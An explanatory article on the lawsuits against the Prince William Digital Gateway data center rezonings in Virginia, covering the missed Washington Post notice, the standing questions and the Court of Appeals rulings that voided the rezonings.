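# The lawsuits over the Prince William Digital Gateway rezonings and the rulings that voided them

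## The project, the December 2023 vote and the newspaper notice that did not run

The Prince William Digital Gateway was a plan for up to 37 data centers along Pageland Lane near Gainesville in Prince William County, Virginia. The land was largely rural and lay next to Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of two major Civil War battles. In December 2023 the Board of County Supervisors rezoned the land for two developers, QTS and Compass Datacenters. Opponents sued, and a circuit judge and then the Court of Appeals of Virginia held the rezonings void ab initio, meaning they never had legal force. QTS dropped the project in July 2026, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026).

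Both rulings were based on the newspaper notices for one public hearing, so a few dates in late November and early December 2023 matter more to the lawsuits than any detail of the buildings.

### From a landowners' idea to a county plan

Local landowners started the project in 2019, when a group of Pageland Lane residents set out to combine their properties and sell them to data center companies, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors approve PW Digital Gateway* (2023). All Virginia News reported that they first approached members of the Board in late 2020. The owners eventually bundled more than 200 properties, according to Data Center Frontier's *Rezoning for PW Digital Gateway Data Centers Approved*.

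They needed two approvals from the Board. The first was a change to the comprehensive plan, the county's long-range guide to what kind of development belongs where. The second was an ordinance rezoning the land, because changing the plan does not change what anyone may build.

The Board took up the plan change in July 2021. The original application covered 27 parcels, but the supervisors widened the study to the whole corridor between Route 29 and Sudley Road, a total of 194 parcels and 2,139 acres according to Prince William County's *PW Digital Gateway* page. The Board adopted the comprehensive plan amendment on November 1, 2022. Potomac Local (2022) reported that five Democrats voted for it and two Republicans against. A third Republican, Peter Candland, who lived in the area where the data centers might go, stayed away and abstained. The amendment designated about 1,300 acres for data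 centers, 800 for parks and 10 for marking historic sites.

In a letter to the county that September, the developers QTS and Compass (2022) said they had signed contracts to buy about 1,650 acres in the plan area. They had filed rezoning applications earlier that year, then put them on hold until the Board settled the plan.

### The three rezonings

The developers applied for three separate rezonings under the names of three companies. H&H Capital Acquisitions was the applicant for the Compass land. QTS acted through GW Acquisition Co. and GW Acquisition Co. I. Judge Stuart A. Raphael (2026), in *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association*, the Court of Appeals opinion that later decided the dispute, gave these figures for the ordinances as the Board approved them:

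| Rezoning | Applicant | Acres | Maximum floor area (square feet) | Height cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compass | H&H Capital Acquisitions | 884 | 11.5 million | 85 feet in most places |
| Digital Gateway North | GW Acquisition Co. I | 534 | 7 million | 83 feet |
| Digital Gateway South | GW Acquisition Co. | 342 | 3.7 million | 60 feet |

The Compass tract lies between the two QTS tracts, which are to its north and south. Each rezoning had its own application and ordinance.

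The three applications cover a total of 1,760 acres, the figure that the Prince William Times (2023) used before the vote. InsideNoVa wrote of roughly 2,100 acres, and Bristow Beat reported that the Board had rezoned 2,133. Those larger numbers describe the whole area of the 2022 plan amendment, including land that none of the applications covered. The three floor area caps total 22.2 million square feet, slightly less than the 23 million that InsideNoVa reported.

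Before the vote, nearly all of this land was zoned agricultural (part of the Compass tract was semi-rural residential). The new classification was "planned business district", with data centers as the main permitted use.

Each rezoning came with proffers, which are conditions that a developer offers to win approval and that become part of the zoning ordinance once the Board accepts them. The proffers for the Digital Gateway capped noise from the finished buildings at 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, measured at the edge of any land zoned for homes. Construction noise and emergency generators running during a power cut were exempt. An August 2023 draft of the Compass proffers, attached to the Prince William County Planning Commission's *Rezoning #REZ2022-00036, Compass Datacenters Prince William County Campus 1* (2023), ran to 37 pages. It limited outdoor construction to 7 a.m. to 9 p.m.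 on weekdays and 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on Saturdays, and let the developer change the number of buildings and their dimensions within the general layout.

### Opposition inside the county government

The county's professional planners objected mainly to that freedom and recommended denying all three applications. The developers had supplied no building footprints or façade drawings, and the planners thought the county would struggle to enforce a design that had not yet been drawn up. They also wanted to know where the power lines would run, although they conceded that the law did not require developers to show this. The developers answered that they would be building for about two decades, for clients whose needs would change, and that the power companies would choose the routes. The power companies would not do so until after an approval.

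The planning commission, an appointed body that reviews applications and advises the Board, agreed with the staff. It opened its hearing on November 8, 2023, and voted the next day to recommend denying all three rezonings, after meeting for almost 24 hours, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William Planning Commission recommends denial of PW Digital Gateway* (2023). The recommendation did not bind the Board. One commissioner, Tom Gordy, told Cary, Clark and Palermo (2023) that the real effect was "to move this to a lame-duck board" before the end of the year.

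Gordy was referring to the election calendar. Ann Wheeler, the Democrat who chaired the Board and supported the project, had lost her party's primary earlier in 2023, in a campaign where anger about data centers played a large part. Her successor, Deshundra Jefferson, also a Democrat, opposed the Digital Gateway and would take office in January. The developers said they had their own deadlines. The Board set its hearing for Tuesday, December 12.

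Supporters made a financial case for the project. County finance officials estimated a potential investment of $24.7 billion and $400.5 million a year in tax revenue, Data Center Frontier reported. The county expected about $100 million from all its data center taxes in 2023. Wheeler later described the project as part of an effort to make the county less dependent on taxes on homes.

### The notice rules in December 2023

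Before a Virginia county can adopt a zoning ordinance, it has to advertise its intention in a newspaper. Prince William County had to follow the notice rules in both the state statute, Code § 15.2-2204(A), in a version that took effect on July 1, 2023, and its own zoning ordinance, § 32-700.60, last amended in 2018.

The two had once matched. Under the older state law, a hearing had to fall between five and 21 days after the second notice. In 2023 the legislature replaced that requirement with a limit on how early the first notice could run. The county did not update its ordinance until November 2024, so at the time of the hearing it still contained the old timetable. Raphael listed what the Board had to do to satisfy both:

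| Requirement | State statute | County ordinance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish notice once a week for two successive weeks, with at least six days between the first and second notices | Yes | Yes |
| Run the first notice no more than 14 days before adoption | Yes | No |
| Hold the hearing at least five days after the second notice | No | Yes |
| State where the public can examine the proposed text | Yes | Yes |

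The last requirement exists because rezoning ordinances are long. A county may print the full text in the newspaper or advertise it "by reference", with a notice of where readers can look at copies. Until 2023, when the legislature dropped the requirement, the notice also had to include a short summary of the proposal.

A clause added to the statute in 2022, usually called the saving provision, covers a locality that has submitted "a correct and timely notice request" to a newspaper that then fails to publish the notice or publishes it with errors. The law treats the locality as having given proper notice if the notice appears in the next available edition of a newspaper that circulates in the area.

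### November 20 to December 11

The Board's plan complied with both sets of rules. The first notice would run in *The Washington Post* on Tuesday, November 28, two weeks before the hearing, and the second on December 5, a week before it.

Shortly after noon on Monday, November 20, the Board's clerk emailed the notice and the two dates to the *Post*. The *Post* replied about two hours later with a price of $7,509.48 and the details of a "saved ad," and warned that saved ads "will not run unless they are scheduled and submitted." Two minutes later it sent a second email asking the clerk to confirm the order by 3 p.m. the next day. The clerk did not reply by the deadline.

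On November 28 no notice appeared. Whether the clerk or the newspaper was to blame became one of the main questions in the lawsuits.

The Board kept the hearing date and bought more advertising. Notices ran in the *Post* on December 2, 5 and 9. All three stated, in the same words, that the county would post meeting materials online when it published the agenda, and that copies of the proposed ordinances and other papers "will be available for review" at the office of the clerk of the Board.

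A resident named Kara Klaas tried to follow those directions at the clerk's office on Monday, December 4. She showed the deputy clerk the December 2 notice and asked for the documents. She later testified that the deputy and the clerk both told her they would not have them until December 7. The clerk also testified that she first received the draft ordinances on December 7, in the agenda package for the hearing. By then two of the three notices had run, and the hearing was five days away. The developers' applications had been open to the public all along, online and at the planning office, but those were not the draft ordinances.

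Also on December 7, the planning staff published their final reports. InsideNoVa reported that the developers had resubmitted their applications after the planning commission's vote and that the updated staff analyses ran to thousands of pages. Republican supervisors complained that they had too little time to read them.

The developers then revised their proffers again in response to the staff. GW Acquisition's *Executive Summary of Proffers and Other Application Information* (2023), a December 11 letter, presented new proffers for the North and South tracts, dated December 10. Compass Datacenters (2023) submitted a revised set dated December 11.

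That same Monday, a lawyer for some of the opponents wrote to the Board, asking the supervisors to postpone the hearing and advertise it properly. The lawyer threatened legal action if they refused.

### The hearing and the votes

The Prince William Board of County Supervisors' *Agenda* (2023) for December 12 set a 10 a.m. start and listed a separate public hearing for each of the three rezonings. Almost as soon as the meeting began, the supervisors went into closed session to talk to their lawyers about "probable litigation". When they came back, Bob Weir, the Republican whose Gainesville district included the site, moved to postpone the hearing "until such date as a proper public notice has issued". He said this would avoid a lawsuit. The motion failed five to three.

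The developers and the staff gave presentations for the next six hours. Public comment then lasted more than 17 hours, through the night. *Supervisors OK Digital Gateway* (Palermo and Cary, 2023) reports that more than 200 residents spoke. Opponents raised concerns about the environment, the battlefield and rural life, while supporters cited tax revenue and construction jobs.

In the early hours of December 13, while residents were still speaking, the developers handed the staff another set of revised proffers. Virginia law allows amended proffers after a hearing has begun if they do not materially affect the overall proposal. Before the vote, Jeanine Lawson, a Republican supervisor, asked the staff about the changes, and the staff said they had not been able to vet them thoroughly.

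Weir moved to deny all three rezonings. Kenny Boddye, a Democrat, voted with the three Republicans for the motion, which failed on a four-four tie. Bristow Beat reported that Weir also moved to send the applications back to the planning commission, which had reviewed only an earlier draft.

Boddye then asked for less data center space on the southernmost part of the site, the part closest to the battlefield, and the developers agreed, according to InsideNoVa. But the total cap for the southern tract does not appear to have changed. It was 3.7 million square feet both in the Prince William County Planning Commission's *Rezoning #REZ2022-00033, Digital Gateway South* (2023), drafted for the November meeting, and in the ordinance as Raphael described it.

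Victor Angry, a Democrat, moved to approve all three rezonings. Wheeler, Andrea Bailey and Margaret Franklin voted with him. The three Republicans, Weir, Lawson and Yesli Vega, voted no, and Boddye abstained. The rezonings passed four to three, and the Board adjourned at 1:14 p.m., 27 hours after the meeting began.

Wheeler cast the deciding vote with less than three weeks left in her term. Vega had suggested during the meeting that the majority was hurrying so that Wheeler could take part. Raphael later thought it unclear whether the rezonings would have passed if the Board had postponed the hearing to advertise it again. InsideNoVa made a similar point at the time, writing that Jefferson and the Republicans together could have stopped the project in January.

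State law gives opponents 30 days to challenge a zoning decision over faulty notice. Two groups sued within that time. The Board and the developers answered both suits with demurrers, which are requests to dismiss a suit because its factual claims, even if true, give no ground for relief.

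## Who sued, what each side wanted and who had the right to sue

The two suits against the rezonings followed two earlier suits against the comprehensive plan amendment. The Washington Times (2022) reported the filing dates of the earlier suits.

- November 30, 2022: Roger Yackel, Roger Miller and a nonprofit called Gainesville Citizens for Smart Growth sued the Board over the plan amendment, along with Ann Wheeler and Peter Candland. A judge dismissed the suit in May 2023.
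- December 5, 2022: The Oak Valley Homeowners Association, which represents a neighborhood of 254 homes just outside the site, and ten residents sued the Board over the same amendment. A judge dismissed the suit on May 25, 2023, but let the plaintiffs rewrite it, and the case went on until December 2025.
- January 12, 2024: The American Battlefield Trust, a nonprofit that preserves battlefield land, and nine residents sued the Board and the developers over the rezonings. This is the Burke suit, after Katy Burke, one of the residents.
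- January 2024: The Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 other landowners also sued the Board and the developers over the rezonings. This is the Oak Valley suit. Most of its plaintiffs had taken part in the association's 2022 suit.

### The suits against the plan

Most members of Gainesville Citizens for Smart Growth lived in the Heritage Hunt subdivision. They argued that the project would harm the environment and the battlefield and bring noise, traffic and "visual blight," according to InsideNoVa's *Judge dismisses second Gainesville group's suit seeking to block Digital Gateway*. They also objected to the developers' influence on the plan. According to Data Center Knowledge, which obtained the complaint, they claimed that the public had no access to the developers' September 2022 letter before the planning commission's hearing and that some conditions for approval repeated the letter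 word for word. The county answered that the suit was a political disagreement with elected officials.

The Oak Valley plaintiffs called the Board's vote "arbitrary and capricious." They said the supervisors had ignored criticism from staff and county commissions, had not waited for a water study and had lowered the value of nearby homes. Data Center Dynamics reported that they also claimed the plan would force taxpayers to buy about 500 acres for parkland. Alan F. Smith, the chief deputy county attorney, replied that the Board did not have to consider other people's views when it amended the plan, and that the plaintiffs had not shown any harm different from what the general public would suffer.

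InsideNoVa reported that both 2023 dismissals were for lack of standing, the right to bring a suit. In the Oak Valley case, Judge James A. Willett said from the bench that the "plaintiffs have acted prematurely" (Muzyk, 2023, *Judge dismisses 2nd lawsuit challenging the PW Digital Gateway data center corridor*). The Board had not yet rezoned any land.

The Oak Valley plaintiffs rewrote their complaint twice, leaving a single claim that the Board had broken state law by failing to "listen to and consider" residents' comments. The hearing on the plan had started at 7:30 p.m. on November 1, 2022, and lasted more than 14 hours, with nearly 240 speakers. When it ended, Wheeler refused to let one supervisor question the staff about the comments. Another supervisor then introduced a resolution written before the hearing, and the Board passed it. The plaintiffs argued that supervisors who had been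 up all night could not have given the comments serious thought.

Willett dismissed this version too, although he now accepted that the plaintiffs had standing. The Court of Appeals affirmed both parts of his decision on July 22, 2025. In *Oak Valley Homeowners Association, Inc. v. Prince William County Board of Supervisors*, Raphael (2025) held that the supervisors would have broken no law even if they had not listened. The statute has detailed rules on how to advertise a hearing, but none on what officials must do with the comments. The US Supreme Court had held in 1984 that citizens have no constitutional right to make the government listen to them. Raphael therefore expected the Virginia legislature to create such a right explicitly if it wanted one.

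He also thought the plaintiffs were treating the Board like a jury. Jurors are supposed to start with an open mind and consider only the evidence in front of them, but legislators may arrive with their minds made up. He didn't see how courts would enforce a duty to listen, and was unsure whether a short recess before the vote, or a line in the motion declaring that the supervisors had listened, would be enough. Supervisors would also feel pressure to testify about their own votes, which legislative immunity normally protects them from having to do.

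Raphael said residents could vote out inattentive officials. That was little help against the rezonings, because Wheeler had already lost her primary when she voted to approve them.

Mac Haddow, the association's president, told Potomac Local that the ruling allowed a public hearing to be "a performative exercise." Brian Buniva, a land use lawyer in Richmond, called the ruling an "absurd result" in Virginia Business' *Digital Gateway opponents score legal win* (2025). Goochland County, also in Virginia, quotes the opinion in its *Defendants Responsive Pleading* to defend a zoning amendment that covers data centers.

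The Supreme Court of Virginia refused to hear the plaintiffs' appeal on December 23, 2025, which left the plan amendment in place. Raphael read the statute as still allowing residents to sue over faulty notice, and both suits against the rezonings included that claim.

### The case against the rezonings

The Burke plaintiffs began with the history of the land. Union and Confederate troops fought at Brawner Farm, next to the site, in August 1862, during the Second Battle of Manassas. The American Battlefield Trust said the data centers would "loom over the battlefield park." The Trust had been acquiring historic land in the area since 2009, including 170 acres of the former Rock Hill Farm, which was a field hospital during the battle. It thinks many of the men who died at the farm are probably still buried there. The complaint also described evidence of two postwar settlements of free African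 Americans, several family cemeteries and possible unmarked war graves, the news site DCist reported.

David Duncan, the Trust's president, said the group was "not against data centers when they are properly sited." The residents worried about their own surroundings. InsideNoVa quoted their complaint that the buildings would turn "a rare island of rural living" into "a dystopian hellscape."

Apart from faulty notice, the Burke plaintiffs had five main legal objections:

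- The developers had not supplied required information about what they would build.
- The county had waived studies, submissions and approvals that it had no right to waive. It had also skipped the special use permit process for data centers outside its "overlay district," the areas it had already opened to them.
- The Board had failed to consider important environmental and historical facts.
- The Board had unlawfully delegated its zoning power. The ordinances did not specify which of the more than 1,750 acres could have which uses, so the developers would make a choice that belonged to the Board.
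- Supervisors had negotiated changes with the developers during the final meeting, without sending the new plans back to the planning commission or advertising them.

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Chap Petersen, a former Democratic state senator, told DCist that the county had ignored the rules "to get this done before a lame-duck Board departed office." The county's own planning staff had raised concerns similar to the plaintiffs' objections about missing information and undefined uses.

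The Oak Valley plaintiffs raised similar objections to the process. Haddow complained to Virginia Business about nondisclosure agreements that kept details from the public. He told Potomac Local that residents had only days to review the final proposal, while the developers had months of access to staff and supervisors.

None of these claims decided the case. At a hearing on October 31, 2024, Judge Tracy C. Hudson dismissed all ten counts of the Burke suit. According to Kraft's *Digital Gateway lawsuit dismissed in Prince William Circuit Court*, for several counts he relied on the rule that a court must uphold a rezoning if its merits are "fairly debatable." A county can easily pass that test. Andrew McRoberts, a lawyer for the Board, told Hudson that "any evidence of reasonableness" was enough. The developers pointed out that high-voltage power lines already crossed the area, so it was not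 untouched countryside.

In the Oak Valley suit, Judge Kimberly A. Irving tried only the notice claim. After ruling for the plaintiffs, she dismissed their six other counts without prejudice, so they could bring them again. The Court of Appeals also decided both cases on notice and did not reach the other claims. American Battlefield Trust's campaign page *Stop the Prince William Digital Gateway and Protect Manassas Battlefield* is therefore wrong to list insufficient review and unlawful waivers among Irving's reasons.

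Petersen seems to have expected this. When he filed the suit, he said the newspaper notice could be the plaintiffs' "ticket" to success, InsideNoVa reported.

### The challengers' supporters

The Coalition to Protect Prince William County, a local group that had led the opposition, paid for the Burke suit. It also joined five other organizations in a friend-of-the-court brief, a filing in which outsiders to a case give the judges their views. The others were the Piedmont Environmental Council, the National Parks Conservation Association, the National Trust for Historic Preservation, the Coalition to Protect America's National Parks and the Association for the Preservation of Virginia Antiquities, also known as Preservation Virginia. The Prince William Conservation Alliance, another local group, did not sue or sign the brief.

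The six groups first filed in the circuit court on October 3, 2024, in support of the Burke plaintiffs. They argued that the Board was "duty bound to give due account" to the historical and environmental effects of its decision, according to American Battlefield Trust's *Leading Conservation Organizations File Amicus Brief In Opposition to World's Largest Data* (2024). They accepted that data centers "have a place in Prince William County" but wanted them somewhere else and on a smaller scale. In January 2026, they repeated their argument about the Board's duty in the Court of Appeals, in support of the Oak Valley plaintiffs (Coalition to Protect America's National Parks, *Leading Conservation Organizations Punch*, 2026).

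The park's managers had objected from early on. In 2021, Brandon Bies, then its superintendent, called the data center proposals "the single greatest threat to the park in nearly three decades," according to the National Parks Conservation Association.

### The case for the project

The Board majority's case was mainly financial. Prince William was growing quickly as people moved out from the closer suburbs, and the new residents needed schools, roads and other services. But the county had few large businesses to tax, so homeowners paid much of the cost. Supporters could point to neighboring Loudoun County, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the country. DCist reported that the Digital Gateway would give Prince William a comparable amount of data center space.

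Supporters could also cite the county's estimate of about $400 million a year in tax revenue. Virginia Business put the developers' projection at $500 million over two decades. That averages $25 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the county's estimate even allowing for slow construction.

QTS told DCist that the Burke suit was "a baseless attempt" to stop a project that would bring new jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in taxes. Compass said it was carrying out "the County's vision," and the 2022 plan amendment gives that claim some support. Prince William County (2022) described the aim as a technology corridor that would also protect "key environmental and cultural resources."

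The developers said they could build the campus without ruining the area for its neighbors. Their proffers included noise limits of 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, and they had studied how the buildings would look from the battlefield.

The landowners who wanted to sell had the most money at stake. More than 100 of them had agreed to sell for a total of $2.1 billion, The Washington Times reported in December 2022. If that total covers the roughly 1,650 acres the developers had under contract that September, the price was about $1.3 million an acre. Landowners had started the project themselves, and the suits threatened a sale they had spent years arranging.

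Trade groups for commercial real estate and home builders filed a brief in the Court of Appeals supporting the Board and the developers.

### Who had standing

Before a court could rule on the notices, it had to decide whether the plaintiffs had standing. Virginia uses a two-part test for people who want to challenge a zoning decision about someone else's land:

1. They must own or occupy property within or close to the land in question.
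2. They must face a particular harm to their own rights or property, or a burden that the general public does not share.

The harm can still be in the future. If one plaintiff passes the test, the court does not need to decide whether the others who want the same relief pass it too.

The plaintiffs had already passed this test in the appeal over the plan. Raphael noted that Virginia's Supreme Court had accepted 2,000 feet as close enough, and 10 of the 11 plaintiffs owned property that bordered the plan area or was within that distance. They had also alleged that the amendment had already reduced the value of their homes. The court considered only their allegations in that appeal, but in the Oak Valley suit against the rezonings, they had to prove them at trial.

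Irving heard the evidence over five days in June 2025 and found that 10 of the 12 plaintiffs had standing. The other two, Yackel and the John C. Hermansen Trust, had presented no evidence. She treated the three rezonings as one project and measured the distance from each plaintiff's property to the edge of the whole area. The Washington Times (2025) quoted her as writing, "The sheer size of this development cannot be overstated." In her view, anyone with standing to challenge the nearest rezoning could challenge all three.

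The Board and the developers appealed on this point, and the Court of Appeals agreed that Irving had made a mistake. The Board had adopted three separate ordinances, and a person who lives near one tract may live far from another. No Virginia appeals court had dealt with this situation, so Raphael drew on a 2006 US Supreme Court case about tax breaks for the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. The taxpayers in that case argued that because they could challenge a local tax break, they could challenge a state one too. The Supreme Court disagreed and required them to show standing for each claim.

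This could have saved part of the project. If no plaintiff had standing to challenge one of the rezonings, the court would have had no basis in this suit for striking it down. Raphael therefore went through the evidence for each one and found that eight plaintiffs had standing between them:

| Rezoning | Plaintiffs with standing | Distance from the rezoned land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compass | Cameron Rohrer | 130 feet |
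| Compass | Jeffrey Jensen, Jose Medina, John Bradshaw, Oak Valley Homeowners Association | Within 500 feet |
| Compass | Gabrielle Pyle | 1,650 feet |
| Compass | Michael Donegan | 1,820 feet |
| Digital Gateway North | Jose Medina | About 1,300 feet |
| Digital Gateway South | Stephanie Chartrand | 986 feet |

The Board and the developers had supplied some of this evidence themselves. The "within 500 feet" figure came from a list of neighboring owners that they introduced at trial. Medina did not know which rezonings were near him, but the Board and the developers' appeal brief gave the distance, and a map attached to it showed that his property was close to the northern tract. They also argued that a dense line of trees separated his property from the tract, but Raphael refused to consider this argument because they had not mentioned the trees at trial.

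The plaintiffs testified about specific harms they expected. Rohrer said that his wife homeschools their six children, so the family is at home most of the time and would hear years of construction followed by constant noise from cooling equipment. He also feared that runoff would pollute his well. Jensen worried about the effect of light, noise and vibration on his 25 beehives, and Medina worried about his two polo horses. Pyle said that the noise might force her family to move because her son is extremely sensitive to sound. Donegan, who had run data centers during 23 years in the Army, called their backup generators "extremely noisy." Chartrand expected noise, a spoiled winter view and a fall in the value of her home.

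The Board and the developers replied that the promised noise limits should ease these fears. Raphael was not persuaded, partly because the developers' own presentation to the Board listed woodland at about 15 decibels and conversation at about 60. Even a campus that obeyed the limits could therefore be far louder than the neighbors were used to. Several plaintiffs testified that it was very quiet at their homes, although the record contained no noise measurements from there. The limits also did not cover construction, and the county's staff had told the Board that they lacked the expertise to assess the limits.

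The view studies did not help either, because they covered the battlefield and not the plaintiffs' homes. At the December 2023 hearing, Bob Weir apologized to the closest neighborhoods, including Oak Valley, because no one had studied the noise and views they would face.

Raphael compared these harms with those in an earlier gas pipeline case, in which a woman had standing because she might be unable to use her driveway during working hours for up to a week. The harms from the data centers would be worse and permanent.

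The plaintiffs did not have to show that a properly advertised hearing would have changed the Board's vote. Bad notice affects everyone in a county, but under a 2023 Virginia Supreme Court ruling, people can sue if the resulting decision would harm them in a concrete way.

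## How the courts decided the dispute over public notice

Two judges of the Prince William Circuit Court considered the same newspaper notices and reached opposite results. Judge Tracy C. Hudson dismissed the Burke suit on October 31, 2024. Judge Kimberly A. Irving held a five-day trial in the Oak Valley suit in June 2025 and voided all three rezonings on August 7.

The courts reached different outcomes but agreed on some of the issues. Kraft reported that Hudson asked the developers' lawyers to leave the notice claim until last because it was "the stickiest issue." Hudson then found that the Board had left too few days between the notices, and between the notices and the hearing. But he ruled that the saving provision excused the Board because it had sent *The Washington Post* a correct request in time. He said the "newspaper's failure" had led to a "tortured analysis" of the dates.

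Chap Petersen, the Burke plaintiffs' lawyer, complained that Hudson had blamed the *Post* although nobody from the newspaper had testified. Elena Schlossberg, who ran the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, was less upset. She said the dismissal spared her side a long trial that it probably would not have won in that county.

Irving refused a similar request to dismiss the Oak Valley suit and scheduled a trial on the notice claim because she thought the documents alone could not show who was at fault. In her ruling, she wrote that the defects were "solely caused by the County, not the Washington Post," according to WTOP's *Judge voids Digital Gateway rezoning in Prince William County*.

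The losing side appealed in each case, and the Court of Appeals took the appeals together. On March 31, 2026, a three-judge panel ruled unanimously against the project (Wittenberg, 2026, *Virginia appeals court halts data center near Civil War battlefield*). The panel considered the questions of law afresh, but would overturn Irving's findings of fact only if they were plainly wrong or had no evidence behind them.

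### Who was to blame for the missing notice

The Board and the developers read the saving provision literally and argued that it "is agnostic" about fault. It applies when a newspaper "fails to publish" a notice, and the *Post* had not published the one for November 28, although the Board had sent the text and the dates eight days ahead.

The Oak Valley plaintiffs replied that the provision protects a county only when the newspaper is to blame. In this case, the Board's clerk had not confirmed the order.

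The evidence at trial favored the plaintiffs. Three *Post* employees said in depositions that they would not send an ad for publication until the client confirmed that the proof was correct. The *Post* had also declined the clerk's request for an affidavit accepting responsibility. The plaintiffs pointed to emails about other ads in which the *Post* had made clear to the clerk whether it had accepted an order. Those emails made it harder to explain November 28 as a misunderstanding. Irving found that the notice did not run because the clerk had failed to confirm it.

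The Court of Appeals accepted this finding, and Raphael held that an unconfirmed order was not the "correct and timely" request that the law requires. He also rejected the literal reading of "fails" and took the word in this context to mean that the newspaper had neglected to do something. Supporters of the 2022 bill that created the provision had described it the same way. One delegate told a House committee that localities should not be "punished because a newspaper is negligent."

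Even the literal reading might not have helped the Board. The provision requires the notice to appear in the newspaper's "next available edition," and the replacement ran four days after the missed date. The provision is also in the state statute, while some of the deadlines were in the county's own ordinance. Petersen had made this second point after losing before Hudson, who thought state law took priority. The Court of Appeals did not need to decide either point.

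### Whether the draft ordinances had to be ready

The notices directed readers to the clerk's office, where copies of the proposed ordinances "will be available." The Board and the developers argued that a county only has to say where the drafts will eventually be. They relied on Virginia's Freedom of Information Act, which requires a public body to release meeting papers when its members get them, and said that releasing the drafts with the agenda package on December 7 was therefore enough. They added that anyone could have read the developers' applications online or at the planning office.

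The building-industry groups, which included the Virginia Association for Commercial Real Estate and the Home Builders Association of Virginia, supported this argument in their brief. They also accused Irving of faulting the county for not having optional papers, such as staff reports, ready in time. Raphael said they had misstated the record. Irving had applied the requirement only to the proposed plans, ordinances and amendments.

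The plaintiffs argued that the text must exist and be available to the public when the notice is published. Their best evidence was testimony from Kara Klaas, a resident who took the December 2 notice to the clerk's office on December 4 and could not get the documents. Irving found that the drafts were not available until December 7, after the December 2 and 5 notices had been published.

The Board and the developers accepted that date in their written appeal. But at oral argument, their lawyer said the drafts had been at the clerk's office on December 2, and cited five pages of the trial record. Raphael wrote that those pages did not support the claim, and the clerk's testimony contradicted it.

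Raphael also agreed with Irving about the law. A county that prints an ordinance in full must have the text first. He saw the option of telling people where to read the ordinance as a way to spare counties from printing long documents, not to give them more time to prepare the text.

The 2023 changes to state law supported this reading. When the legislature stopped requiring a summary in each notice, it also barred boards from allowing a more intensive use of the land than the one in the documents "made available for examination" under the notice rules, unless they held another hearing. That limit makes little sense if the documents do not yet exist. Irving had also pointed out that, without a summary, residents depend on the documents to decide whether to attend a hearing.

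The developers' applications could not substitute for the ordinances because they were different documents and the notices had sent readers to an office other than the one that had the applications. Raphael also thought that the Freedom of Information Act imposed a separate duty. If it set the timetable for zoning notices, a board's chair could withhold a draft until the day before a hearing, which "would invite sandbagging."

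The draft has to include the proposed proffers when a county advertises, but after proper notice its board can still make appropriate corrections and accept limited changes to the proffers.

### Which notices counted

The Board needed at least six days between its first and second notices. Under the county's ordinance, it also needed at least five days between the second notice and the hearing on December 12. Its original plan met both requirements, but no pair of the notices that actually ran did:

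| Notices treated as first and second | Days between them (at least 6) | Days from second notice to hearing (at least 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 28 and December 5 (original plan) | 7 | 7 |
| December 2 and December 5 | 3 | 7 |
| December 2 and December 9 | 7 | 3 |
| December 5 and December 9 | 4 | 3 |

The Board and the developers wanted to count the December 2 and December 9 notices. They said state law requires a county to publish "at least twice," so it clearly allows more than two notices. If a county advertised every day for two weeks, its second notice would run one day after its first, and nobody would think the public had too little warning. The industry groups called it "absurd" to punish a county for advertising more than required.

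Raphael thought this argument had "logical force." He did not decide whether a third notice can count as the second, because the December 9 notice had other problems. The draft ordinances were at the clerk's office by then, but not when the two earlier notices ran, so only one notice met the document requirement, and the law requires two. The missing documents would have invalidated the notices even if their dates had met the legal requirements.

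The December 9 notice was also too close to the hearing. The Board and the developers argued that the county's five-day rule no longer applied because the legislature had overridden it in 2023 by removing the same rule from the state statute. But under Virginia law, a statute overrides a local ordinance only if the two "cannot coexist." The county could have followed both, and the Board's own plan for notices on November 28 and December 5 would have done so. The Supreme Court of Virginia had held in 2006, in a case about Arlington County, that a rezoning is void if a county violates its own zoning ordinance in adopting it.

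### Whether people who knew about the hearing could complain

The Board and the developers also argued that the plaintiffs could not complain about the advertising because they had all had actual notice of the hearing. This defense could have defeated the notice claim no matter how flawed the notices were.

Section 15.2-2204 of the Code of Virginia requires two kinds of notice for many rezonings. Subsection A covers newspaper notices to the general public, and subsection B covers written notices to the owners of the affected land and their neighbors. Under a clause in subsection B, a person who knew about a hearing or took part in it gives up the right to challenge the decision over a failure "to receive the written notice required by this section." The Board and the developers argued that the legislature would have written "subsection" instead of "section" if it had meant only the written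 notices.

They also had two precedents. In *Norfolk 102 v. City of Norfolk* (2013), two bars challenged a city council's decision to revoke their permission to offer entertainment and serve alcohol. The Supreme Court of Virginia held that the bars had waived "any challenge to the notice" because their representatives had attended the meeting and some had spoken.

The more recent precedent was an April 2025 Court of Appeals decision, *Michael H. Drewry v. Board of Supervisors of Surry County, Virginia*. Drewry, a member of the county board, had attended three hearings on a methane gas facility and voted against it. He then sued over the notices. Judge Humphreys (2025) held that Drewry had waived any complaint about his own notice and could not sue over anyone else's.

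Irving thought these cases required her to accept the defense. She still ruled for the plaintiffs, because she found that three of them, Ian Mirkes, Jose Medina and Michael Donegan, had not known about the hearing and so had not waived their complaint. Irving found that ten plaintiffs had standing. Bisnow's *Judge Throws Out Zoning Approval For 2,100-Acre Northern Virginia Data Center Project* confused standing with waiver when it reported that these three had standing because they had not spoken at the meeting.

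Her reasoning alone would not have voided Digital Gateway South. She had treated the three rezonings as one project, so Mirkes, Medina and Donegan could challenge all of it. The Court of Appeals rejected that approach and required a plaintiff with standing for each rezoning. Medina lived close enough to challenge Compass and Digital Gateway North, but none of the three plaintiffs lived near the southern tract. Stephanie Chartrand was the only plaintiff who did, and she had spoken at the hearing. If speaking there waived her complaint, nobody in the Oak Valley suit could challenge the southern rezoning.

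The Court of Appeals held that the waiver applies only to written notice. Raphael began with the statute as passed in 1993, which had separate paragraphs on advertising and written notice and mentioned only written notice in the waiver. Later amendments kept the two apart. When the legislature reorganized the statute into subsections in 1997, the commission revising it said that it had made no substantive change. Raphael thought this explained why the waiver still said "section."

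He also questioned how far the waiver would extend if it covered advertising. A county might not advertise at all, and a resident who happened to hear about the meeting would be unable to sue. Newspaper notices are meant to bring in the wider community, so one person's attendance does not make up for them.

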